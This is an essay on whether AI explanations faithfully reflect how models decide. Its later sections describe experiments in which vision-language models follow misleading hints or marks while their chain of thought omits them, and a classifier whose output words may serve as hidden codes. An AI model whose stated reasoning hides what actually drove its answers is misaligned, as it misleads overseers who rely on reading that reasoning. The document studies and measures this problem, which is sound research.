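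When the team then cut the tag out of the pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" decision weakened greatly, while the neural network's barely changed. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari switched the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". A narrator given one of the tagged photographs and the label "horse" would presumably write about a horse, and perhaps a rider. That explanation would be roughly right for the neural network but wrong for the Fisher-vector classifier, which relied heavily on the tag.

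The argument has limits. A sentence could mention both the eyes and the water, or be too vague to conflict with either classifier. Real decisions also draw on many features in different proportions, so a sentence will often be partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring faithfulness by degrees for similar reasons. The argument also does not show which of the two classifiers the sentence misdescribes. The sentence might happen to be faithful to the classifier in use, but the narrator would have written the same sentence about the other one, so separate evidence is needed to show that it fits.

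Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an assumption that seems to contradict the two-classifier argument, which faults a narrator for giving the same explanation for two models that make the same decisions. They found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions.

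Most of the conflict disappears once one considers which inputs the models agree on. The eye classifier and the water classifier agree about one photograph, and perhaps about a whole test set, but they disagree about a grebe on land, so the assumption doesn't imply that they reason alike. The assumption seems doubtful even for models that agree on every possible input, since one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a table.

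Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption without defending it. They note that, in theory, it would allow an explanation method to count as faithful if it gave the same explanation for every model that perfectly mimics the original. A narrator that receives only the picture and the label passes this test automatically, because it has no information about the model. That seems a good reason not to define faithfulness by this test.

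### When the narrator also receives activations

One objection is that real narrators often receive more information. The bird narrator also receives the classifier's activations, which usually differ from one classifier to another, so it could write different sentences about two different classifiers.

It could, but the argument still works if the two classifiers differ only in their last layer. Let $h_1$ be an activation that is high for a red eye and $h_2$ one that is high for water, and let the last layer compute

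$$s = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2$$

For a photograph with both features, $h_1 = h_2 = 1$. A last layer with $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 0$ gives a score of 1 because of the eye, and one with $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 1$ gives the same score because of the water. The narrator receives the same activations and label in both cases, so it writes the same sentence. The real classifier's last layer takes thousands of activations as input and only has to give the right species the highest score, which many different sets of weights could probably do.

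Activations do help rule out causes. If they contain no trace of the water, the last layer can't have used it, and a narrator that mentioned water would be wrong. Also giving the narrator the last layer's weights would answer this version of the argument, because the two classifiers would then give it different inputs. But the narrator would still have to learn how to use those inputs, and imitating the workers' sentences wouldn't teach it that.

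At least some people who build such systems accept this. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* quotes researchers from the University of California and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics on a system that explains image recognition in words. They wrote that its explanations have access to the model's hidden state but "do not necessarily have to align with the system's reasoning process".

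### People invent reasons too

Peter Norvig, Google's research director, said in a speech in Sydney on 22 June 2017, reported by Computerworld, that people make a decision first, and when somebody asks about it "they generate an explanation and that may not be the true explanation". He suggested that machine learning might end up in the same place, with one system trained to get the answer and another trained to explain it, which is the Hamlet strategy. His comparison raises the question of why anyone should expect a network's explanation to be more reliable than a person's.

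In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about its quality, and nearly all denied that the position could have mattered.

Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In a famous case, the left half, which controls speech, saw a picture of a chicken's claw, while the right half saw a snowy scene. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When asked about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain was in much the same position as a narrator that receives only the picture and the label. It had seen the claw and the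 shovel but not the snow, so it came up with a reason that connected the shovel to the chicken.

Simply Statistics' *The Machines Learn But We Don’t* (2017), a reply to Norvig, accepted that people's explanations differ from how they decide. This difference shows that fluent, sincere explanations can be wrong about causes, as one would expect from the two-classifier argument, but it doesn't make a narrator's sentence any more faithful.

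There are also reasons to be more tolerant of people than of networks. The shoppers were wrong about the stockings, but their eyesight and background knowledge were much like the experimenters'. Because people have this much in common, they can often guess when someone else's stated reason is doubtful. It is much harder to guess that a horse classifier depends on a tag in the corner of the image.

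People can also be answerable for the reasons they give. In the article from The Economist that Low reposted, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber observed that people tend to construct reasons to suit their interests and the knowledge they share with their listeners, instead of describing how they reached the decision. He thinks people give reasons so that others can evaluate what they do and believe. A reason can serve that purpose without being an accurate report. If a manager says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience, and hires someone with less experience the following week, she will have to explain the inconsistency. The narrator's explanations don't constrain the bird classifier's later decisions in this way, because they don't change its weights.

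Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017) summed up Norvig's speech as an argument that intelligent computers shouldn't have to explain themselves. Computerworld reported a milder position, that explanations are good to have but aren't enough. Norvig imagined a lender refusing him a loan and telling him he didn't have enough collateral. He couldn't tell from that explanation whether collateral was the real reason or the lender disliked the colour of his skin. He said he could learn more from the lender's decisions across a wide variety of cases.

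This is the two-classifier argument applied to lenders, and Norvig's remedy is to look at more behaviour. That can mislead, because a lender who cares only about collateral may still turn down one group more often if that group has less of it. But comparing applicants with similar collateral, unlike the sentence about collateral, would give some evidence about causes.

### Is a good justification enough?

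A defender of the bird narrator could accept all this and still argue that a justification is useful. A proof is just as good if the mathematician first guessed the theorem while half asleep. Similarly, a reader who can see the red eye, and who knows from a field guide that Western Grebes have red eyes, has a reason to accept the label however the classifier arrived at it. For someone learning to identify birds, that may be enough.

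Justification works here because the reader can check both the photograph and the field guide. Without those checks, a fluent justification is poor evidence that the label is right, because the narrator receives the label as an input and generates text to support it. It also produced a justification when the classifier mistook an albatross for a cactus wren. A reader who can't judge the evidence independently, as will often happen with a medical scan, can judge only whether the sentence sounds plausible.

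An explanation can help users even when it is completely wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with more sensible highlighting, and so do better, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

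Some purposes, however, require the actual cause of a decision. In the pneumonia case, a narrator that had learned from doctors' notes might have justified sending an asthmatic patient home by mentioning that she was young and had a normal temperature. Both statements could have been true and medically sensible, and the doctors would never have found out that the network treated asthma as a good sign. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that someone will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

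### Rudin's objection to separate explainers

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants people to stop using separate explainers for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be equal to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

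This argument works best against explainers that try to stand in for the whole model. A sentence about a single decision, such as "the classifier relied on the water", can leave almost everything out and still be correct. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly observe that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, but they conclude that researchers should find out when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

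Rudin's stronger point is that an explainer can match a model's predictions almost perfectly while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and used it to accuse COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it's entirely possible that COMPAS uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, rather than race itself. She can't be sure, because the company that owns COMPAS keeps it secret. The problem is worse for the bird narrator, which doesn't have to match the classifier's predictions.

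She also shows that some explanations barely depend on the label. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influence a network's decision. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. The bird narrator has the opposite fault. Its explanations depend too much on the label, as the colours it invented for "painted bunting" showed. Someone who saw only the explanation for the correct label would probably find either method convincing.

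Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can understand in the first place. Where the inputs are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. On data from a county in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The Hamlet strategy is based on the assumption that understandable models would usually be less accurate. A chart in DARPA's call for proposals shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but Rudin objects that the chart wasn't based on any data.

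Photographs are harder, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. For these, Rudin describes a network that her colleagues trained to recognise birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical parts from the training photographs, called prototypes. The score for a species is a weighted sum of the similarities:

$$\text{score} = u_1 s_1 + u_2 s_2 + \dots + u_m s_m$$

Here $s_j$ measures how closely some part of the picture resembles prototype $j$, and $u_j$ is the weight of that prototype for the species. When the network labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow, it can display the heads, throats and feathers it compared, along with the weights it used to determine the label. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from.

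She expects understandable models to exist for many other tasks, because the data usually allow many different accurate models, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. The two-classifier argument relies on the same fact. When there are many accurate models, a narrator can't infer from the label which one it is describing, but the people who build the system have more models to choose from.

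Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. The sparrow network seems to need such a test. It learns its own measure of similarity, so when it matches two heads, a person may assume that it is comparing their stripes when it is responding to the lighting. The display would then correctly show which parts the network compared, but not why they matched.

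### Reasons people have no words for

A narrator could have all the information it needs about a classifier and still lack the words to report it. The Economist noted that systems of this kind "can go only as far as a human being can", since they imitate human explanations. People can describe a picture of a bird much more easily than the energy supply of a large data centre, where, according to the article, AI already does better than they do. AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, made some moves that human experts couldn't explain, so nobody could have written explanations of those moves for a narrator to learn from.

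Sometimes the words exist but the people who write the training sentences have no reason to use them. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the picture. The network only accepts square pictures, so software fills in the missing strips, and for aeroplanes the strips were mostly plain blue. Changing how the software filled them in strongly affected the network's output. Anyone can understand this once it is pointed out, but no one describing a photograph of an aeroplane would think to mention it. The researchers missed it when they inspected the network's heatmaps by eye, and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

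People can also find words for something new after they discover it. Nautilus describes how Adrian Thompson used software in 1996 to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. Some components weren't connected to the rest, but the circuit didn't work without them. After several experiments, Thompson found that they affected their neighbours through small fluctuations in the local electrical field. He could explain this because he had investigated the circuit, but a narrator that learns by imitation has only the sentences that people wrote before anyone investigated.

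Many of the patterns that networks respond to may have no name, like the static that strongly activated some of AlexNet's units. If the bird classifier relied on such a pattern, a narrator's most faithful explanation would be that it had no words for the reason. But the narrator learned only from sentences that describe birds, so it would write about a beak or a wing instead.

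## Where the narrator stands relative to the decision

The bird narrator writes its sentence after the classifier has picked a label, so the sentence can't affect the label. Other systems give the narrator different information, and some produce the words before the decision. The table compares four arrangements, one of which has two rows because the order in which a model writes its answer and its reasons matters a great deal.

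| Arrangement | What the narrator receives | Can its words affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate narrator tied to the target network's attention | The scene, weighted roughly as the target network weighted it, and the target network's output | No |
| One model, answer first | The image, the question and the answer | No |
| One model, reasons first | The image and the question | Yes, but the image can also affect the answer directly |
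| Label computed from words alone | The image | Yes, and the image has no other route to the label |
| Agent trained to act on its own messages | The agent's memory | Yes, at least when the memory is missing |

### A narrator that follows a driving network's attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, set out to explain a network that had learned to drive by imitating people. This controller takes in the last four frames from a dashboard camera, along with measurements such as the car's speed, and puts out an acceleration and a change of course. Its lower layers divide the scene into 240 regions and describe each one with 64 numbers. An attention step then gives every region a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average:

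$$y = \alpha_1x_1 + \alpha_2x_2 + \dots + \alpha_{240}x_{240}$$

Here $x_i$ is the description of region $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The later layers get their information about the scene from $y$, so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. (It can still matter indirectly, because the controller computes the weights from the whole picture.)

The team froze the controller and trained an LSTM to write sentences such as "the car stops because the light is red". They tied it to the controller in two ways. Under strong alignment, the narrator receives the controller's own weighted averages. Under weak alignment, it computes its own weights $\beta_i$, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's:

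$$L_a = \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i \log\frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i}$$

If the controller puts 0.9 of its weight on one region and 0.1 on another, and the narrator splits its weight evenly between the two, the sum is about 0.37. The sum is zero when the two sets of weights match.

The sentences to imitate came from Mechanical Turk workers, who watched 77 hours of driving and explained the driver's actions as if they were driving instructors. They couldn't ask the drivers for their reasons, so they had to guess. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody can currently obtain training data that truly describes the controller's reasons.

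Alignment seems to help in some cases. In one video, the controller was attending to the vehicle in front. The aligned narrators wrote that the car ahead was moving slowly, while a narrator without alignment wrote that the car was turning right. The overall gains are harder to interpret. The best aligned narrator scored 69.5 on a version of CIDEr and the unaligned one scored 62.0, but they described different controllers, because the team had also trained some controllers to focus on fewer regions. When the narrators described the same controller as the unaligned one, weak alignment scored 64.2 and strong alignment 62.2. These scores also measure resemblance to the workers' sentences, so they are evidence of plausibility.

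People rated the three narrators similarly. At least two of three judges accepted 66.0% of the weakly aligned narrator's explanations, 64.0% of the unaligned narrator's and 62.4% of the strongly aligned narrator's. With 250 video clips, the top two differ by only five clips. These gaps are too small to show that faithful explanations are sometimes less convincing, though that would explain why the strongly aligned narrator, which is the most closely connected to the controller, scored lowest.

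Strong alignment guarantees that the narrator works from the same weighted mixture as the controller. But one region may contain both a traffic light and a pedestrian, and the narrator doesn't receive the later layers that determine which of them makes the car brake. The region may also have had no effect on the decision. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that tested which attended regions affected a controller's output and so cut the highlighted pixels by about 60%, but they left that step for future work.

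### Answering first and explaining afterwards

The system that makes a decision can also explain it. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built a system that answers questions about pictures and then gives a reason. When shown a picture of a hot dog and asked whether the meal is healthy, it answers "no" and mentions the hot dog and toppings. It also highlights the region of the picture that it weighted most while writing the reason.

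Park and colleagues trained their system on explanations written by people, about 42,000 for questions about pictures and 54,000 for pictures of activities such as mowing a lawn. This was an advance on the bird narrator, which had only descriptions to learn from. Judges compared the system's explanations with human ones, and rated 45% of its explanations for questions as at least as good. The figure was 35% when the same system was trained on descriptions.

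The model chooses an answer first, then passes it to the explaining part along with the picture and the question. Each part has its own attention weights. Park and colleagues compared both sets of weights with regions that people had marked as the best evidence. For activities, the correlation was 0.39 for the explaining part and 0.01 for the answering part. The explaining part had learned to highlight what a person would point to, but the answering part attended to other regions. An earlier version of the paper, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), acknowledges that the model may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies the decision.

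The explanations helped people guess whether the system's answer was right. Half the system's answers were correct, and people guessed right 57.5% of the time without an explanation and 70.0% with one. For activities, the figures were 51.5% and 80.5%. But people saw only the correct answer, not the system's, and the explanation often reveals the system's answer. When the system misidentified an activity as vacuuming, its explanation fitted vacuuming. A narrator given only the system's answer could therefore do well on this test.

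Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) argued in *NLX-GPT* that using separate models to answer and explain disconnects the explanation from the reasoning. They used a single language model, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-2, to write both the answer and the explanation. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes the output as one string, with the answer followed by "because" and the explanation, whereas in the bird system a template supplied the "because".

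Human judges scored the results 83 on questions about pictures, against 72 for the best earlier system. The single model also answered those questions slightly more accurately (83% against 80.5%), but it was less accurate at judging whether a sentence follows from a picture (74% against 79.5%). Sammani and colleagues claim its explanations are "intrinsic" and connected to the reasoning behind the answer.

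The order of the words is a problem for this claim. With $I$ for the image, $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $e$ for the explanation, the model's probability for the whole string is

$$p(a, e \mid I, q) = p(a \mid I, q)\; p(e \mid I, q, a)$$

The model determines the answer using the first factor, before it generates the explanation. Training on explanations may have changed the weights and so influenced answers in general, but the explanation of a particular answer does not influence that answer.

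Sammani and colleagues also mention that their model can explain another system's answer if the user types that answer after the question. The model then writes the explanation it would have written had it given the same answer to the same question about the same picture. This is convenient, but two systems that reached the same answer for different reasons would get the same explanation, as in the two-classifier argument. A single model that both answers and explains can draw on its own earlier computations, but training it to imitate people's explanations doesn't teach it to do so.

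### Sarkar's argument

Today's vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, are much more capable than NLX-GPT. But when a user asks one why it gave an answer, it still writes its response after the decision has been made. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that such text isn't an explanation of the model. He writes about language models in general, but his argument also applies to those that accept pictures.

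When a user asks a model to explain an output, the software runs the model again, and the model again predicts one word after another to suit the request. A real account of how the model produced the first output would have to draw on the activations, weights or training data behind it. If the model can't access that information while writing, its explanation can reflect it only by luck. Sarkar thinks the same is true when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in one prompt. He calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain.

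His example of the danger is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyers had asked about the cases and not about how the model worked, but the story still illustrates his point that a model's comment on its own output has no more authority than the output.

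The argument's weak spot is its conditional premise, because current language models have some access to their earlier computations. When a model writes a new word, it can draw on activations from earlier positions in the text, including some of those that produced the answer. It could therefore, in principle, report something about them in a later sentence, but it would still need training that rewards accurate reports.

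Sarkar would keep these texts, but he suggests that when asked for an explanation, a model should say that it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer. That would turn the text back into a justification, which readers can judge on its merits.

### Reasoning before the answer

His argument is most persuasive about text that follows the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. The software feeds this text back into the model, and the model computes its answer from the picture, the question and everything it has written so far. If $r$ is the reasoning, the probability of an answer is

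$$p(a \mid I, q) = \sum_r p(r \mid I, q)\; p(a \mid I, q, r)$$

The reasoning appears in the last factor, so it can help cause the answer. This is a real difference from NLX-GPT, and a fair reply to Sarkar if he claims that the text is never part of the process.

The last factor also still includes the image and the rest of the input. A misleading hint, for example, can influence the answer directly, in which case the reasoning text may play no part in producing it. The hint can also influence the reasoning, which then helps to cause the answer even if it never mentions the hint. Suppose a hint recommends "red", the model writes that a purple shape looks red, and the answer follows from that sentence. The sentence helped to cause the answer, but anyone trying to find out what went wrong would also need to know about the hint.

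Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue in a 2026 paper that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is reasonable if faithfulness means that the text helped produce the answer. But faithfulness in this sense doesn't help someone who hopes to discover hidden influences by reading the text, and most experiments on vision–language models test whether the text reveals those influences.

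### Does the reasoning mention the cue?

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi ran the main 2025 experiment in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They took 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, such as a pillow in a red box and a desk in a blue one, and made two versions of each, one with a cue favouring the right answer and one with a cue favouring the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint that the answer was A or asterisks around one option. Others were in the picture, such as a written hint, a thicker box around one object, or the objects' left and right positions.

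The team tested twelve models and kept only the cues that shifted a model's accuracy by more than chance would explain. They then looked at the questions that a model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. For each question, another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or left it out. The reasoning counted as faithful only if it relied on the cue.

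For most of the models, the reasoning almost never acknowledged relying on a cue, however much the cue had moved the answers. The exceptions were four that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers: QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Even these acknowledged cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and practically never mentioned the thickness of a box or an object's position. (OpenAI released only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so some omissions may come from the summary.)

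Balasubramanian and colleagues also used photographs of waterbirds and land birds, some against the wrong background, which raises a worry similar to the one about the grebe and the water behind it. Some models relied heavily on the background. VLM-R1 was right 93% of the time when bird and background matched and 29% when they didn't. But here the reasoning often mentioned this reliance, at rates from 41% to 94% depending on the model. These models have learned from far more than descriptions of birds, and a person might also give "it is standing in water" as a reason.

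Another task asked whether the celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. More women than men in the collection are blond, so models could use gender as a shortcut. Eleven models acknowledged using gender 0% of the time, and the twelfth 1%. The team suggests that models acknowledge a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable, but says it has no theory to explain the pattern. The contrast with the bird results is also weaker than it looks, because gender usually changed accuracy by only a few points and never by more than ten. For most of these photographs, a chain of thought that didn't cite gender may therefore have been correct.

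Sometimes the text shows the influence of a cue without mentioning it. In one case the reasoning described a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when a cue favoured the wrong answer, so they could serve as a warning. They were rarer with cues in the picture, where a warning would be most useful.

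Some influences on a model's answer are so odd that few people would expect its explanation to include them. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that simply including an answer tag, which marks where the answer goes, pushed models towards completing the pattern, often without checking the picture. Large commercial models such as GPT-4o were especially sensitive to the tag.

### More disclosure, more mistakes

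A model whose reasoning names a misleading cue is not always less likely to follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model with public weights, for the colours of polygons in 50 scenes that it got right without any cue. When they added marks to the image that indicated a wrong colour, the model gave that colour in 44 scenes, and its reasoning didn't mention the marks in 40 of those. When they also added a written hint suggesting the same wrong colour, the model followed the cues in 49 scenes, and its reasoning mentioned at least one cue in all but six of those.

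So the text had become much more open, though still incomplete, while the answers got slightly worse. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 came with reasoning that mentioned the written hint but not the marks. Someone who relied on that reasoning and removed only the hint would have been back at 44 errors out of 50.

Asking for more openness didn't fix this. When prompted to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues, the model mentioned a cue in its reasoning for 39 of 40 polygon scenes, up from 33. But it followed the cues in all 39 of those scenes, no fewer than before. With the same request, errors on recoloured photographs rose from 83% to 95%.

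The effect varies widely between models. The newer Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks in only 8 of 48 polygon scenes. In 2026, Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on commercial models, combining a misleading mark with a misleading hint. When asked which of two pictures was closer to a third in style or appearance, the GPT model (recorded as gpt-6-luna) followed these cues 19 times out of 22 and never mentioned them. On recoloured photographs, it followed them in none of 48 attempts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them for 20 of 42 polygons and mentioned them every time. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them for 15 of 36, twice without mentioning them. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that newer models can still be influenced by cues they don't mention.

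### Which part of the reasoning does the work?

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text affects the answer. They gave 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, placed different texts where its reasoning would go, and had it choose an answer.

| Text placed before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's reasoning with the misleading cues present | 3 |
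| The model's reasoning from the version without cues | 30 |
| Only the answer from the version without cues | 38 |
| Reasoning from the version without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

Swapping in the reasoning from the version without cues changed 37 of the 50 answers, so the text clearly had a causal effect. That supports the reply to Sarkar. But the bare answer had a stronger effect than the reasoning, and the reasoning had almost no effect without the answer. The model seems to have copied the conclusion it found in the text, whatever argument led to it.

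The experiment shows that even when changing the text changes the answer, the stated reasons may not have produced it. It doesn't show that reasoning never matters. Once the answer was removed, most of the remaining text was generic advice about how to approach the question, and more specific observations might have helped. Naming an object's colour also needs little reasoning, unlike a long calculation.

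### When the label depends only on the words

A stricter design removes the direct route from picture to answer. In *Seeing in Words*, Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that turns a photograph into a short list of words and computes the label from those words alone. They kept the weights of BLIP, a captioning model, fixed and trained only a set of numbers that steer which words it produces and a final layer that turns those words into a label.

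Each word $w_i$ has a fixed list of numbers $E(w_i)$ that stands for it. The final layer averages these lists over the $n$ words and computes a score for each category $c$:

$$s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_c \cdot E(w_i)$$

where $v_c$ and $b_c$ are weights learned for that category. Because this is a plain sum, anyone can calculate exactly how much each word added to the score for "trombone", or delete a word and see whether the label changes. Two classifiers with this same final layer can't produce the same words and then choose different labels. The price is that the order of the words is lost, so a black bird with white wings and a white bird with black wings would get the same scores.

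On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best version got 68.9% right. A classifier that used BLIP's ordinary captions got 42.8%, presumably because captions leave out details that separate similar categories. Saifullah and colleagues don't compare their system with an ordinary image classifier, but ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, gets about 76%, so relying on words seems to reduce accuracy. Two changes meant to make the words more readable or less repetitive lowered the system's accuracy to 64.0% and 62.1%. *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-shot Classification* (2019) found that forcing a classifier's information through words can hurt its performance, especially when there is little language to learn from.

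The words are also strange explanations. For a photograph of an English springer spaniel, the system produced "dog", then "span" and "bern" repeatedly. For a photograph of three people in a laboratory, whose correct label was "lab coat", it produced "fish", "aquarium" and "oyster" several times in a row. Those words don't describe the picture, whatever label the system computed from them.

Training rewards words that help the final layer, even if the layer uses them in ways that don't match their ordinary meanings. "Oyster" could become a code for some visual pattern unrelated to oysters. A single word has room for such a code, since choosing among 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information and a word from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry nearly 15.

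Even when it uses ordinary words, the explanation covers only the second half of the process, from words to label. If the horse classifier that relied on a tag in the corner had worked this way, it might have written "horse" because of the tag and then computed the label from that word. The word would have caused the label, but it wouldn't have helped a reader find the tag.

### Training an agent to act on its own messages

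In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), the DeepMind researchers Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz tried to get a causal connection without forcing everything through words. They used an agent, a network that moves about in a simulated house and learns from rewards. Four rooms each contain a duck with a nonsense tag such as "dax" or "plork". The agent is told to collect the dax, for example, and gets a reward if it touches the right duck. The tags usually stay where they are for the next round, so remembering them helps the agent get more rewards.

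The agent keeps a memory $m_t$, and an added network turns this memory into a message $z_t$ about which duck is where. Roy and colleagues distinguish two standards for these messages. A message is correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour fits it, for example if the agent heads for the room where the message places the dax. It is causally faithful if changing the message changes the behaviour to match. An ordinary message can't meet the second standard, because the agent doesn't take it as input.

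The obvious remedy is to feed the message back into the agent:

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1},\, z_t,\, m_t)$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is what the agent sees next. This hardly helped. The memory already contains everything in the message, so the agent has no reason to learn to use the message.

The solution was to reset the agent's memory at random moments in training to its state at the start of the episode, but leave it the latest message. An agent that has just found the dax in the red room then has only the message to go by, and earns more reward by acting on it. Roy and colleagues tried two other training goals. In one, the message had to help the reset agent reconstruct its lost memory, and in the other, it had to help the agent behave as it would have with the memory intact.

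To test the result, the researchers reset the memory, inserted a message that placed the wanted duck in a randomly chosen room, and recorded whether the agent went there. When the messages were in a simple code, all three methods made the agent follow inserted messages far more often than feeding the message back had, and learning from rewards worked best. Messages written as sentences, such as one placing the dax in a particular room, worked less well, possibly because each sentence covered only one duck while the code covered all four. The memory-reconstruction method had little effect with sentences. Inserting correct messages also helped the agent find ducks it hadn't yet located, so the same channel can be used to steer it.

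This is the only system described here whose training directly rewards a connection between the message and the behaviour. But the messages report where the ducks are and leave out the agent's goals and plans. The agent also learned to write them from the ducks' true locations, which the researchers could supply because they had built the house. Nobody has a comparable list of true reasons for a bird classifier's decisions. The test also works only after a reset. In normal operation, the agent's memory and the message contain much of the same information, so the message may not have affected what the agent just did, even if it would have guided the agent after a reset.

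## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a list of a network's true reasons to compare its explanations with. It is much easier to measure whether an explanation resembles what a person wrote, whether people find it convincing, or whether it matches the image. Many published scores measure one of these and provide little evidence of what caused the decision.

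### Scores that measure something else

Automatic metrics such as METEOR and CIDEr score an explanation by how closely it resembles a human one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that this can favor an explanation for a label the model didn't choose. If the correct label is A but the model chooses B, the human explanation supports A, so the model's explanation scores higher if it also supports A.

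These scores aren't even good at measuring plausibility. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for models that explain their answers about pictures, gives the example of concluding that a girl is happy because she has a big smile, or because her team just scored a goal. Both explanations are good, but they have few words in common.

The benchmark therefore relies on human ratings. Workers on Mechanical Turk answer the question themselves, and the benchmark discards the ratings of anyone who gets it wrong. They then say whether the explanation justifies the answer. "Yes" counts as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. The average rating $S_E$ is multiplied by the model's accuracy $S_T$ to give an overall score:

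$$S_O = S_T \times S_E$$

The score is the model's accuracy multiplied by the average rating of its explanations, so a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and an average rating of 0.7 scores 0.56. Raters judge only explanations of correct answers. Explanations of wrong answers score zero, on the simplifying assumption that they are always false. That assumption is wrong for faithfulness, because if a network mistakes a sofa for a bed, a faithful explanation would mention a bed.

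Raters also judged explanations that people had written for the correct answers, and gave "yes" or "weak yes" to between 83% and 91% of them, depending on the dataset. The writers weren't explaining any model's decisions, so an explanation can get a high rating without any connection to a model.

In *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, Mao, Teotia and colleagues require both a correct label and a correct rationale. They asked GPT-3, a language model, which visible features distinguish each category, then used Google image search to find pictures of the category showing each feature. Twenty people checked 200 of the results and on average judged 86% of the annotations correct.

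The model under test ranks sentences such as "This is a photo of a castle because there is a moat" by how well they match the picture. The candidates include every combination of category and rationale. The model gets the rationale right if the rationale from the image search appears in the top five sentences, and its label is the most common category among those five.

CLIP is a network that matches pictures with text. The largest version in the comparison got both the category and the rationale right for 43% of pictures in a set with 10 categories. In a set with 1,000 categories, it got both right for 0.7% of pictures, although it got the category right about half the time. It matched one photograph with a sentence saying that it showed a castle because there was a wading bird. The scoring may be unfair in some cases, because a rationale about towers would count as wrong for a photograph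 found by searching for a moat, even if the photograph also showed towers.

Mao and colleagues then trained a small set of extra inputs to CLIP on their pictures and rationales, which raised the 43% to 71%. This shows that CLIP became better at matching pictures with suitable reasons, but not that it recognises castles by their moats. A model that recognised castles by wading birds would score lower if it gave the birds as its reason.

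### Changing the input

If a change to the input changes the decision, a faithful explanation of the new decision should mention what changed. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test for text in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. One of the tasks they used was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

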